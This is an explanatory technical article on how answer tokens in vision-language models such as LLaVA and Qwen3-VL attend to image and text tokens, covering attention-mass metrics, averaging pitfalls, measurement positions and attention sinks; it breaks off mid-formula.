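# How answer tokens attend to images and text in vision-language models, and how losses can steer that attention

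## How does a vision-language model read an image and a question together?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. The usual design is a transformer, a neural network that uses attention to move information between parts of its input. Attention is a kind of weighted average, with weights that the network computes separately for each input. Anyone with the model's files can inspect these weights, so researchers have used them to estimate how much of an answer came from the picture and how much from the text. Some have also tried to improve answers by increasing the weights on the picture. Whether either approach makes sense depends on how the model processes the picture. This section follows one example, a photograph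 of a red bus with the question "What color is the bus?"

### From pixels to one sequence

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA by connecting an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures into numerical features, divides the image into a grid of square patches and outputs one vector per patch. These vectors differ in length and coordinates from those the language model uses, so a small connecting component, called a projection, converts them. The projection is a single trained matrix in the first LLaVA and a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

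The results are image tokens, one for each patch. No image token spells out a word such as "bus". LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and turns it into 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, while InternVL3.5 merges neighboring patches to get 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The question about the bus is about six tokens long.

The model then joins all the tokens into one sequence. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) gives the typical order as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the image tokens, then the question tokens. The model adds answer tokens to the end one at a time. In this basic design, the language model processes image tokens exactly as it processes text tokens.

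Some newer models feed the image into the language model more than once. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses ordinary image tokens but also takes features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and adds them to the image tokens' vectors in the language model's first three layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which of these two inputs determines the answer. They recolored an object from red to blue in only one input and asked for its color. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL (8 and 32 billion parameters), recoloring the ordinary image tokens changed 65–74% of the answers, while recoloring only the later features changed none. In DeepStack, an older model with the same kind of design, recoloring the ordinary tokens changed 5% and recoloring the later features changed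 63%. So for simple color questions, it is fair to think of the image as entering Qwen3-VL at the start, though they also found that the later features gain influence when the first copy of the image is poor.

### Attention and its fixed budget

At each position in the line the model keeps a vector, the position's state. An attention layer multiplies every state by trained matrices to make three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. (The query is a technical term here. Every position has one, including the image tokens, and it has nothing to do with the user's question.) The layer compares the query of the position that attends, the source, with the key of each position it may attend to, the targets. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, the weight from source *i* to target *j* is

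$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j .$$

The dot product of a query and a key scores how well they match. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the key vector, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights.

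Both sums stop at *i* because the causal mask prevents a position from attending to anything after it. Because the image comes before the question, the question tokens can attend to the image tokens, but the image tokens can't attend to the question. The states of the 576 image tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about the bus or the weather, and the model can select what matters for the question only at the text positions.

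Suppose a sequence has only four tokens, one each for the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer position. The answer position's scaled scores for these tokens are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and then the image's score rises from 1 to 2.

| Target | Score | Weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Image | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Question | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.15 |
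| Answer position itself | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.05 |

The other three scores did not change, but their weights all fell by the same proportion because the weights must sum to one. More attention to the image therefore always means less attention to other tokens, and whether this helps depends on what those tokens were contributing. The weights sum to one even when no token in the sequence is useful.

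A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and within each head a token's attention weights sum to 1. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. A model has dozens of layers, so "the attention of the answer to the image" is a large collection of numbers, and papers differ in how they average them.

### How a word comes to carry part of the picture

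Each layer adds to a position's state rather than replacing it, so the state is a running sum. The layer first adds the output of its attention step to the existing vector, then adds the output of its feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

In an early layer, the question token "bus" may attend partly to the image tokens that cover the vehicle. Their values go into its state, which then holds information about both the word and a red object. In a later layer, the answer position may attend to "bus" and pick up the color from there. Anyone who adds up the attention weights in that later layer will count this as attention to text, even though the information came from the image. The answer position can also attend to the image tokens directly, and experiments are needed to measure how much information takes each route.

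Image tokens also have running states. In *Just MLPs*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) separate two roles of an image token. It supplies keys and values to the text, and it also attends to other tokens and changes from layer to layer. They tested removing the second role. In Qwen3-VL-4B, with the repeated image entry switched off, the average score over nine benchmarks was 80.1. Giving every layer the same unchanged image vectors lowered it to 60.7. When small trained add-ons adjusted those vectors for each layer, without any attention by the image tokens, the score rose to 74.4. The text therefore needs image vectors suited to each layer, but small add-ons can predict most of that adjustment from the initial vectors.

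### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The model first processes all prompt positions in parallel, layer by layer. The last layer's state at the last prompt position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to pick the first answer token. The first "answer position" is therefore the last position of the prompt. The model then appends the chosen token to the sequence, computes the states for that new position only, picks the next token, and repeats these steps until it produces a stop marker.

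During the first phase, the model stores the keys and values of every position in every attention layer in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the photograph again for every word. Each new answer token computes its own query and compares it with the stored keys. Answer tokens get information about the photograph only from this cache and from the answer tokens before them. Because the question tokens have already been processed, a change to attention made only in the second phase cannot affect what they gathered from the image.

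Lei and colleagues' timings show how the work on image tokens is split between prompt processing and generation. On a video benchmark, their shortcut for these tokens sped up prompt processing by a factor of 1.50 but generation by only 1.13. Peak memory hardly changed because the model still had to store the keys and values of all the image tokens.

Some layers in current models have no attention weights. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B lists 32 layers, of which only 8 use the kind of attention described above. The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which fold all earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size and, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes, have no attention weights. The fixed-budget picture therefore applies to only a quarter of the model's layers, though these may be the ones that matter for images. Lei and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they removed the image's contribution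 from the summaries in all 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, but dropped substantially on two benchmarks when they stopped text from attending to the image in just two of the attention layers, the twelfth and sixteenth of the 32. Alibaba has since released a newer generation, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), but much of the research on attention uses older models with attention in every layer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, for instance, worked with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

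### What training rewards

The standard training objective is the next-token loss. For a correct answer of *T* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the average surprise at each correct token, given everything before it. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39 (with natural logarithms), and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, to bring the loss down.

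Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, often with some of the parameters frozen. Liu and colleagues made LLaVA this way. They first trained only the projection on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies. They kept the encoder frozen throughout and computed the loss only on the answer tokens.

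The formula has no term for attention. Suppose that buses in the training text are mostly red. A model that writes "red" for that reason gets the same loss on this photograph as a model that found the color in the image. A model's language prior is what it would answer from such text statistics alone, with no image. Training leaves the prior in place because it is often right. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that the next-token loss gives only a weak and indirect signal about where to attend. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) study how to make published data useless for fine-tuning. The same overlap between image and text evidence is an obstacle for them, because a model deprived of one can still learn from the other.

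When the model is shown a green bus, the language prior may produce a hallucination, which in this field means fluent text that does not match the image. The language prior is only one cause. *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that uses the image but infers the wrong thing from it, reporting a dining table because there is food in the picture.

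### Two ways to compare distributions

Attention weights from one position form a probability distribution, and so do the model's predictions for the next token. Much of the research comes down to comparing two such distributions, before and after some change, or actual against desired. The commonest measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

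Suppose *P* splits its weight evenly between image and text, 0.5 each, and *Q* gives 0.9 to the image and 0.1 to the text. The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is 0.51, while that of *Q* from *P* is 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. Because the order matters, a reported KL divergence is ambiguous unless the paper states the order.

Total variation distance is simpler to compute, as half the sum of the absolute differences. For the same pair it is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, which is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The two measures can respond differently to the same change. If *Q* becomes 0.99 and 0.01, the total variation rises only to 0.49, while the divergence of *P* from *Q* triples to 1.61, because KL is large when *Q* gives almost no weight to an outcome that is likely under *P*. This is normal with hundreds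 of image tokens, since most of their weights are tiny.

### A record of what?

Attention weights are the coefficients with which a head mixes its inputs, so they can look like a record of which inputs the model used. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and pointed to heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

An attention weight does not measure the size or content of the value it multiplies. The hallucination method of Li and colleagues leaves the weights unchanged but replaces the values behind the strongest image weights with an average, which shifts the next-word distribution towards hallucination. They also report that text tokens favor the later part of the image sequence because of how the model encodes position, so some of the weight reflects a patch's position rather than its content. Attention to the word "bus" also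 counts as attention to text, even when the token carries information from the image about the bus being red.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki observe that, in the final layers, answer tokens attend little or not at all to the image tokens that matter most for the question. They consider this a defect that leads to wrong answers, and they may be right. But we would expect the same pattern if the relevant image information had already moved into the text tokens by then, and we cannot tell which explanation is correct from the attention weights in those layers.

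## How is attention mass measured?

Each answer token has one attention distribution per head and layer. Even Qwen3.5-4B, which has only eight attention layers with 16 heads each, has 128 distributions per answer token. To get a figure such as "20% on the image", researchers have to choose which attended tokens to sum over, whether to divide by the number of those tokens, which heads and layers to average, and at which position to measure. Depending on these choices, the same model can appear to rely on the image or to neglect it.

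All the recipes start from one sum. Let $a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ be the weight from source position *i* to target *j* in head *h* of layer *l*. The attention mass that this source gives to a group of tokens *G* is

$$m_i^{(l,h)}(G) = \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}^{(l,h)} .$$

If the groups cover the whole sequence without overlap, their masses add up to 1. Papers divide the tokens differently. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, use three groups: image tokens, prompt text and previously generated tokens. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, also separate out chat-format tokens, such as line breaks and the markers that open and close a turn. In one of their examples, the first marker received about 0.3 of the total attention mass in LLaVA-OneVision-7B.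 With only three groups, that 0.3 would count as prompt text, and a reader could easily mistake it for attention to the question.

### Total share and share per token

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, used four groups: the system prompt, the image tokens, the user's instruction and the output so far. For each group and layer they computed two numbers,

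$$\lambda^{(l)}(G) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_i^{(l,h)}(G), \qquad \varepsilon^{(l)}(G) = \frac{\lambda^{(l)}(G)}{|G|},$$

where *S* is the set of answer positions, *H* the number of heads and $|G|$ the number of tokens in the group. They call the first "attention allocation" and the second "attention efficiency", and averaged both over 1,000 image-text pairs that they gave to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The allocation is a sum over the whole answer, so the four allocations add up to the number of answer tokens. Dividing by that number turns them into shares of the budget.

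If 576 image tokens share an attention mass of 0.2 and 40 text tokens share 0.3, with the rest going elsewhere, each image token gets about 0.00035 and each text token 0.0075. The text gets 1.5 times as much attention as the image in total, but about 22 times as much per token. The total better indicates how much of a head's output comes from image values. The share per token is more useful for deciding whether a particular token is worth the computation, which Chen and colleagues wanted to know because they were looking for image tokens to discard.

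The share per token also depends on how finely the model divides the image. Chen and colleagues note that a later version of LLaVA turns an image of 672 by 672 pixels into 2,304 tokens instead of 576. Even if the image's total mass stayed at 0.2 at the higher resolution, each image token would get 0.00009, and the gap between text and image tokens would grow from 22-fold to 86-fold.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, made the per-token comparison into an index. With *T* for the text tokens and *V* for the image tokens, and with *A* for the attention that each group receives over the whole answer, their Modality Dominance Index is

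$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A(T)/|T|}{A(V)/|V|},$$

which is 21.6 in the example above. For the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B they report an index of 33.1, and they describe this as text dominance. In those same layers, the image tokens together received 54.4% of the attention to the input. Someone who read only the index would probably conclude that the model was ignoring the picture.

Attention percentages from different papers are comparable only if they have the same denominator. The 54.4% is a share of the attention to input tokens alone, because Wu and colleagues leave out the answer so far and rescale the rest to add up to 1, whereas Chen and colleagues count the output as a fourth group. If earlier answer tokens received 30% of all attention, the 54.4% would be only 38% of the total.

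Their second index, the Attention Efficiency Index, divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. In the example this is 0.6 divided by 40/616, or 9.2. For a single input with known token counts, each index can be calculated from the other, although Wu and colleagues call them complementary. High values on both are therefore no stronger evidence than a high value on one.

Attention to the generated text is hard to measure well with either totals or per-token shares, because the text grows as the model writes. There is none when the model chooses the first answer token, and by the hundredth it may be longer than the question. Its total share can rise just because it contains more tokens, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the model depends more on its own words.

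### What averaging hides

If one head has an image mass of 0.90 and another has 0.02, the first puts almost all of its attention on the image and the second puts almost none there. Their average of 0.46 wrongly suggests that each head puts about half of its attention on the image.

*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) measures the image mass of each head separately, from a text position, and finds that most heads have low values and relatively few have high ones. It first selects the heads with high image mass, then keeps the ten of these with the lowest spatial entropy, which is low when the attention weight sits in compact clusters of patches rather than being scattered over the image. Averaging over all heads would have mixed these ten with many others that carry little information about where an object is.

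Averaging can also produce a trend. Wu and colleagues tested whether redundant tokens weaken attention by repeating the non-text tokens five and ten times in audio, time-series and graph models, while leaving the text unchanged. In the graph model, the index for the last two layers rose from 0.20 to 0.69 and then to 1.35. They conclude that the extra tokens dilute attention.

Some of that rise could come from averaging the heads before taking the ratio. In the two-head example, we can count everything outside the image as text and assume that each copy of an image token gets the same score as the original. Having ten copies of every image token then raises the first head's image mass from 0.90 to 0.99 and the second's from 0.02 to 0.17. Within each head, the ratio between a text token's weight and an image token's weight doesn't change, because in a softmax that ratio depends only on the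 two scores. But the average image mass rises only from 0.46 to 0.58 while the number of image tokens rises tenfold, so an index that averages the heads first rises about sixfold. In a real model the copies would not get identical scores, because they sit at different positions, and we can't tell from the published figures how much of the effect is real dilution. Computing the index separately for each head would help separate the dilution from the effect of averaging.

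Averages over layers raise the same problem, and the terms for layers are also confusing. Wu and colleagues use "late" for the last two layers, while Chen and colleagues use "deep" for every layer after the second, which is 30 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gupta and colleagues average over all layers, but they checked whether this was safe by splitting two models into early, middle and late layers. The changes were sharpest in the late layers and much flatter in the early ones, but they went in the same direction. The overall average is therefore a fair summary of when attention to the picture rises in those two models on that task, but a poor one of how much it rises in any particular layer.

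Rescaling a layer-by-layer curve can also lose information. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) plots the mean weight per image token across the layers of five models, after rescaling the values to a common range from lowest to highest. This shows in which layers a model attends most to image tokens, but not whether one model attends to them more than another does, so it helps that the paper also plots the total weight on each segment of the prompt. The prompts contain several example images with captions, and the totals separate these examples from the image the model has to describe.

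The remaining average is over answer tokens. Suppose the model writes "The bus in the picture is red." and the image mass is 0.05 for every token except "red", where it is 0.30. If the sentence has eight tokens, counting the full stop, the average is 0.08. Most of the words in an answer are there for grammar, so averaging over a long answer can hide the one token with high image mass. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by labelling each answer token with its role, such as "words before the fruit's name" or "the fruit's name", and averaging only within a role.

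### Measuring against a baseline

Some tokens get a lot of attention at every step, whatever the model is writing. The turn marker with its 0.3 is one of these. To remove such constant effects, Gupta and colleagues first average a group's mass over all *L* layers and *H* heads, and then subtract the group's mean over every step of every answer in the dataset:

$$\alpha_i(G) = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_i^{(l,h)}(G), \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_i(G) = \alpha_i(G) - \bar{\alpha}(G).$$

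A centred value of +0.06 for the image means that the share of the position's attention on the image is six percentage points above the dataset mean. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the fruit's name and the words before it differed by about this much. The centred values of all the groups add up to zero at each step, so if one group is above its mean, at least one other is below.

Subtracting the mean removes information about how much attention a group receives overall. A group can have a centred score of zero whether it receives 30% of the attention mass or 0.1%, so centred scores cannot show that a model attends more to text than to the image. They also depend on the dataset. In the fruit task, half of each answer concerns a math puzzle unrelated to the picture, which keeps the image's mean low and makes the peak at the fruit's name stand out. The same raw mass would stand out less in a dataset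 of pure image descriptions.

Gupta and colleagues infer from the first marker's near-zero centred value that it has little effect on the output, but a token that the model needed equally at every step would also have a value near zero. Their better evidence is that accuracy did not fall when they prevented the model from attending to the marker.

*Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) uses a different baseline, for individual patches instead of whole groups. The paper argues that a single attention map can mix evidence for the question with patterns that appear whatever the user asks, so it compares the map with one from a run without the question. A patch that gets as much attention without the question as with it is unlikely to be evidence, even if it is the brightest on the map. For our bus, this comparison would help to separate patches that matter to the color question from patches that always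 attract attention. A dataset mean for the whole image could not do this because it does not distinguish between patches.

### The whole distribution, or only the part inside the image

The group totals do not record where in the image the attention went. Zhao and colleagues, who need a measure that they can use inside a loss, keep every target token separate. For a set of source positions *S*, they average over heads and sources but not over layers:

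$$\bar{a}_j^{(l)}(S) = \frac{1}{H\,|S|} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}^{(l,h)} .$$

The result is one distribution per layer over all the tokens in the sequence, including text. Adding up the entries for the image tokens gives the head-averaged image mass. The sources don't have to be answer tokens. Zhao and colleagues also apply the formula to a short text they insert into the question, to measure how that text attends to the patches they altered most.

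Esmaeilkhani and Latecki are interested only in whether the model looks at the right part of the picture. They take one source position, *i*, and rescale each head's image weights to add up to 1 before averaging the heads:

$$q_j^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{a_{ij}^{(l,h)}}{m_i^{(l,h)}(V)}, \qquad j \in V .$$

The division removes all information about how much attention the image received. If every head gave the image a hundredth as much attention in the same pattern, $q$ would not change. A model that almost ignored the image could therefore get a perfect score, as long as the attention it still gave the image was on the bus.

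Rescaling each head separately before averaging also gives every head equal weight. Suppose one head has an image mass of 0.60, with 0.54 on the bus and 0.06 on the sky, and a second has an image mass of 0.01, with 0.001 on the bus and 0.009 on the sky. If we rescale each head and then average, the result is 50% bus and 50% sky. If we average first and then rescale, the bus gets 89%. Both orders are valid, but with the first, a head that gives 1% of its attention to the image counts as much as one that gives 60%. If most heads have low image mass, the result mainly reflects heads that hardly attend to the image.

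The table shows how four measures respond to the same changes in a single hypothetical head. The head starts with an image mass of 0.2 over 576 tokens, all of it on the bus. The last two columns give the total variation distance from the starting distribution.

| Change | Total image mass | Share per image token | Shift in distribution over all tokens | Shift in distribution within the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
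| None | 0.20 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0 |
| All image attention moves from bus to sky | 0.20 | 0.00035 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Image mass falls to a tenth, same pattern | 0.02 | 0.000035 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Four times as many image tokens, same total mass | 0.20 | 0.00009 | not comparable | not comparable |

The two group measures do not change when attention moves from the bus to the sky, but they do when the model nearly stops attending to the image. The measure within the image changes as much as it can in the first case and not at all in the second. Zhao and colleagues' distribution over all tokens responds to both, but if the image has little mass to begin with, a complete change of focus within it will look small.

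### At which position?

At each position, the model takes one token as input and predicts the next. In "The bus is red.", it predicts "red" at the position whose input is "is", and the full stop at the position whose input is "red". To see what the model attended to when predicting the color, we therefore read the attention weights at "is", one position before "red". For the same reason, when Gupta and colleagues block attention to the image as the model names a fruit, they wait until the last written token is "is".

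An error of one position is easy to miss because the plot may still look sensible. Gupta and colleagues found that attention to the image is high when the model is about to write "strawberry" and also at the next step, when "strawberry" is the input. They suggest that attention is high at the second step because the input word is related to the picture. A researcher who read the weights at that step by mistake would still find a peak, but would learn little from it about how the model picked the word.

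Some published formulas leave out the position that predicts the answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use the last row of the attention matrix for the prompt and answer together, on the grounds that the last answer token summarizes what the model has focused on. Many of their questions have the answer "Yes" or "No", and for these the formula, read literally, measures attention at the position whose input is that word, after the model has already predicted it. Zhao and colleagues' formula has a similar gap. Its set of answer tokens starts with the first answer token, so it leaves out the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts that token. This makes little difference for a long answer, but for a one-word answer it leaves out the only position that matters. Both papers use their formulas in losses, where the exact position may matter less than it does in a study of how a model arrived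 at its answer.

Words split into several tokens complicate the measurement. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes "peaches" as "pe" and "aches". The first token largely determines the fruit, so the position before "pe" is more informative than the one before "aches". Averaging over both mixes attention from choosing the word with attention from completing it.

Prompt positions can also be sources, but they can attend only to what comes before them. In the prompts that Gupta and colleagues gave to LLaVA-OneVision, the image comes before the text, so the text positions can attend to it. In their prompts for Qwen2.5-VL, the text comes first, so the causal mask makes its image mass zero. Chen and colleagues rank image tokens for removal by the average attention each receives from all other tokens. Image tokens make up 64% of the input, so much of this ranking reflects how they attend to one another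 rather than what is needed for the answer.

### Where the measure changes meaning or fails

All these measures assume that attention is divided between image and text tokens. Some models instead insert cross-attention layers between the ordinary layers, and in these the text positions attend only to image features. The image gets all the attention in the cross-attention layers and none in the ordinary ones, so an average over all layers would reflect only how many layers of each kind the model has. How much the image contributes depends on the size of the vectors that the cross-attention layers add to the text. A map of where attention falls within the image is still meaningful. Dos Santos and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo, a model of this kind, on captions but restricted their attention analysis to models that receive the image as input tokens.

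A model can also select visual information before its language model runs. InstructBLIP, which dos Santos and colleagues analyzed, has a component that reads the user's instruction while extracting features from the image. The language model's attention weights don't show this earlier selection.

In models like Qwen3.5, the $L$ in the formulas has to be the number of layers with full softmax attention. A "layer-averaged" image mass then leaves out the Gated DeltaNet layers, which Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* classes as linear attention. When Qwen3.5 is compared with an older model that uses softmax attention throughout, the average therefore covers only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers but all of the older model's. People who build on these models also have to treat the two kinds of layer differently. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence*,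 removed the causal restriction in the full-attention layers to let every token attend to every other, but left the linear layers unchanged.

Even when a layer computes attention weights, they may not be available to measure, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute the layer's output in blocks and never store the full matrix of weights. Gupta and colleagues had to run their models in the slower "eager" mode, which writes out the whole matrix. The memory this requires grows with the square of the prompt length. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the 128 matrices of Qwen3.5-4B would have 12.8 billion entries in total, or about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. A study that needs only the answer positions could avoid most of this memory use by recomputing the rows for those positions from the queries and the stored keys.

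Outsiders cannot measure attention mass in closed models, because the companies that sell access to them return text and not attention weights. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in their tests, but could compare them with the open models only on accuracy. Sengupta and colleagues started from an earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro miscount when someone has altered a familiar picture, for instance by adding a star to a flag. They reproduced the errors in Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, which they chose partly because they could inspect the internals, and measured attention there. This is a sensible workaround, but attention in the open models is only indirect evidence about the closed ones, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

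## Where does attention go while the model answers?

In most of the open models that researchers have measured, image tokens get a small share of the attention in most layers, while a few tokens with almost no meaning get a large share. These shares are averages over many words. Attention to the image rises at the word in an answer that depends on it, and blocking attention to the image there harms the answer far more than blocking it a few words earlier.

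### The average picture

In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the other 30. In the first two, an image token received on average half as much attention as a system prompt token. In the other 30, it received 0.21% as much. The system prompt as a whole took 85% of the attention in those layers, although its text is the same for every image. If the prompt is about 35 tokens long, these figures imply that all 576 image tokens together received roughly 3%.

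Chen and colleagues suggested that the early layers gather the image information relevant to the question into a few text tokens, which they call anchors, and that later layers attend to the anchors instead of the image. If so, the model should be able to do without many of the image tokens after the early layers. Their method, FastV, ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive at a chosen layer and discards the lowest-ranked ones after that layer. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score over two captioning benchmarks and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

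| Image tokens removed | By attention, after layer 2 | At random, before the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 55.2 | 40.4 |

Removing half the image tokens after layer 2 saved 45% of the computation with almost no drop in scores. At this level of removal, using attention to choose which tokens to remove helps only a little. In a test on a retrained copy of the model, removing a random half after layer 2 gave scores of 99.5 and 68.3 on two captioning benchmarks, compared with 100.1 and 70.0 using the attention ranking. This suggests that the pictures contain a lot of redundancy. Scores on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, hardly changed with any of the removals. The model scored 34.8 with the full image and 34.7 after 90% of the image tokens were removed at random before the first layer, so it was probably getting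 very little from those pictures.

Averaging over 30 layers also hides a pattern in the same model. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B layer by layer. Text tokens received more attention per token than image tokens at every depth, which agrees with the earlier result. But the first layer spread its image attention almost evenly over the patches, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention with no clear pattern, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few patches, usually the ones that contained the evidence. On a dataset in which people had marked the region needed for each answer, the deeper layers favored the marked region even when the model's answer was wrong. Image attention can therefore be small in total and still be concentrated on the relevant region.

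dos Santos and colleagues found a similar curve in LLaVA and in Idefics2, another open model, when these wrote captions. Attention per image token starts high, falls sharply, rises in the middle layers and rises again near the end. In InstructBLIP it starts low and grows with depth. They attribute the difference to training, because InstructBLIP's developers kept its language model frozen throughout, and a frozen language model cannot learn to give image tokens special treatment in its early layers. They also replaced the example pictures in the prompt with black rectangles and saw no substantial change in how attention was distributed. At least for those example pictures, the amount of attention an image received had little to do with what it showed.

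Newer models mostly show the same imbalance. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, according to *Look on Demand* (2026), image tokens far outnumber text tokens but receive more total attention only in the early layers. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) gave models four worked examples with pictures and measured the attention per token to the examples' text and images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text received more attention in every layer, and the images received almost none. But in Gemma-3-12B, some layers attended more to the text and others more to the images.

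Attention to image tokens also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) finds that this attention drops sharply in the deep layers when a model answers questions about pictures but stays high at all depths when it generates pictures. This suggests that the drop has more to do with producing text than with a general inability to attend to images.

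Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, measured attention in a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B, when it was asked which of four assembly diagrams matched a video of someone building IKEA furniture. At the last position of the prompt, averaged over all heads and six layers, the diagrams received 8.1% of the attention and the video frames 5.0%. Adding a written description after each diagram reduced these shares to 3.9% and 3.3%.

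Some decline in attention to the diagrams and video was inevitable, because total attention is fixed and the added text takes a share. Within one head, simple dilution would lower both shares by the same proportion, but the diagrams' share fell by 52% and the video's by 34%. Averaging over heads could produce part of that difference, but we would also expect it if the descriptions partly replaced the diagrams as a source of information. Whether this is bad depends on the task. Across 17 open models, adding the descriptions lowered accuracy at matching diagrams to video by 3.1 percentage points on average and raised accuracy at putting diagrams in the right order by 19.5 points.

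Sengupta and colleagues also report relatively little attention to image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL. When the models miscounted objects by a wider margin, more of their attention went to the text they had already generated. This may reflect the length of the answers rather than the models relying on their own text over the picture. Errors grew with the number of objects, and some prompts asked for a structured list of every object. With such prompts, a picture of 45 stars produces both a larger error and a much longer answer, which receives more attention because of its length alone.

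### Attention sinks

In Chen and colleagues' attention maps, the 85% on LLaVA's system prompt is concentrated in a few narrow vertical lines. Each line is one token that nearly every later position attends to, called an attention sink. The 85% therefore does not mean that the model keeps referring back to its instructions.

A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's weights must sum to one, even at positions where the head has nothing useful to add. The head can add almost nothing at such a position by putting the weight on a token whose value vector contributes very little. The first token of the sequence suits this role because every later position can attend to it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that sinks in language models often occur at early positions and special tokens, and that image encoders have them too. Some researchers regard the sinks in encoders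 as artifacts of the softmax, while others think the encoder uses them to collect information about the whole image.

An attention sink can be necessary even if it carries almost no meaning. When Chen and colleagues removed the first half of the system prompt, the score on a captioning benchmark fell from 100.3 to 17.5, and the model no longer produced valid answers on either set of multiple-choice questions. Removing image tokens at the same depth never did comparable damage.

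Sinks also occur among the image tokens. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to certain patches whatever word it was processing. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches got high attention for both "knife" and "cup". In our red bus example, these might be a few patches of empty sky that get high weights at "color", "bus" and "red".

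They traced these patches to the tokens' states. The state of a token in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, and in the irrelevant patches one or two of these numbers were enormous. They were the same entries, numbers 1415 and 2533, that are enormous in the first token of the sequence. Kang and colleagues call them sink dimensions and measure them with

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}},$$

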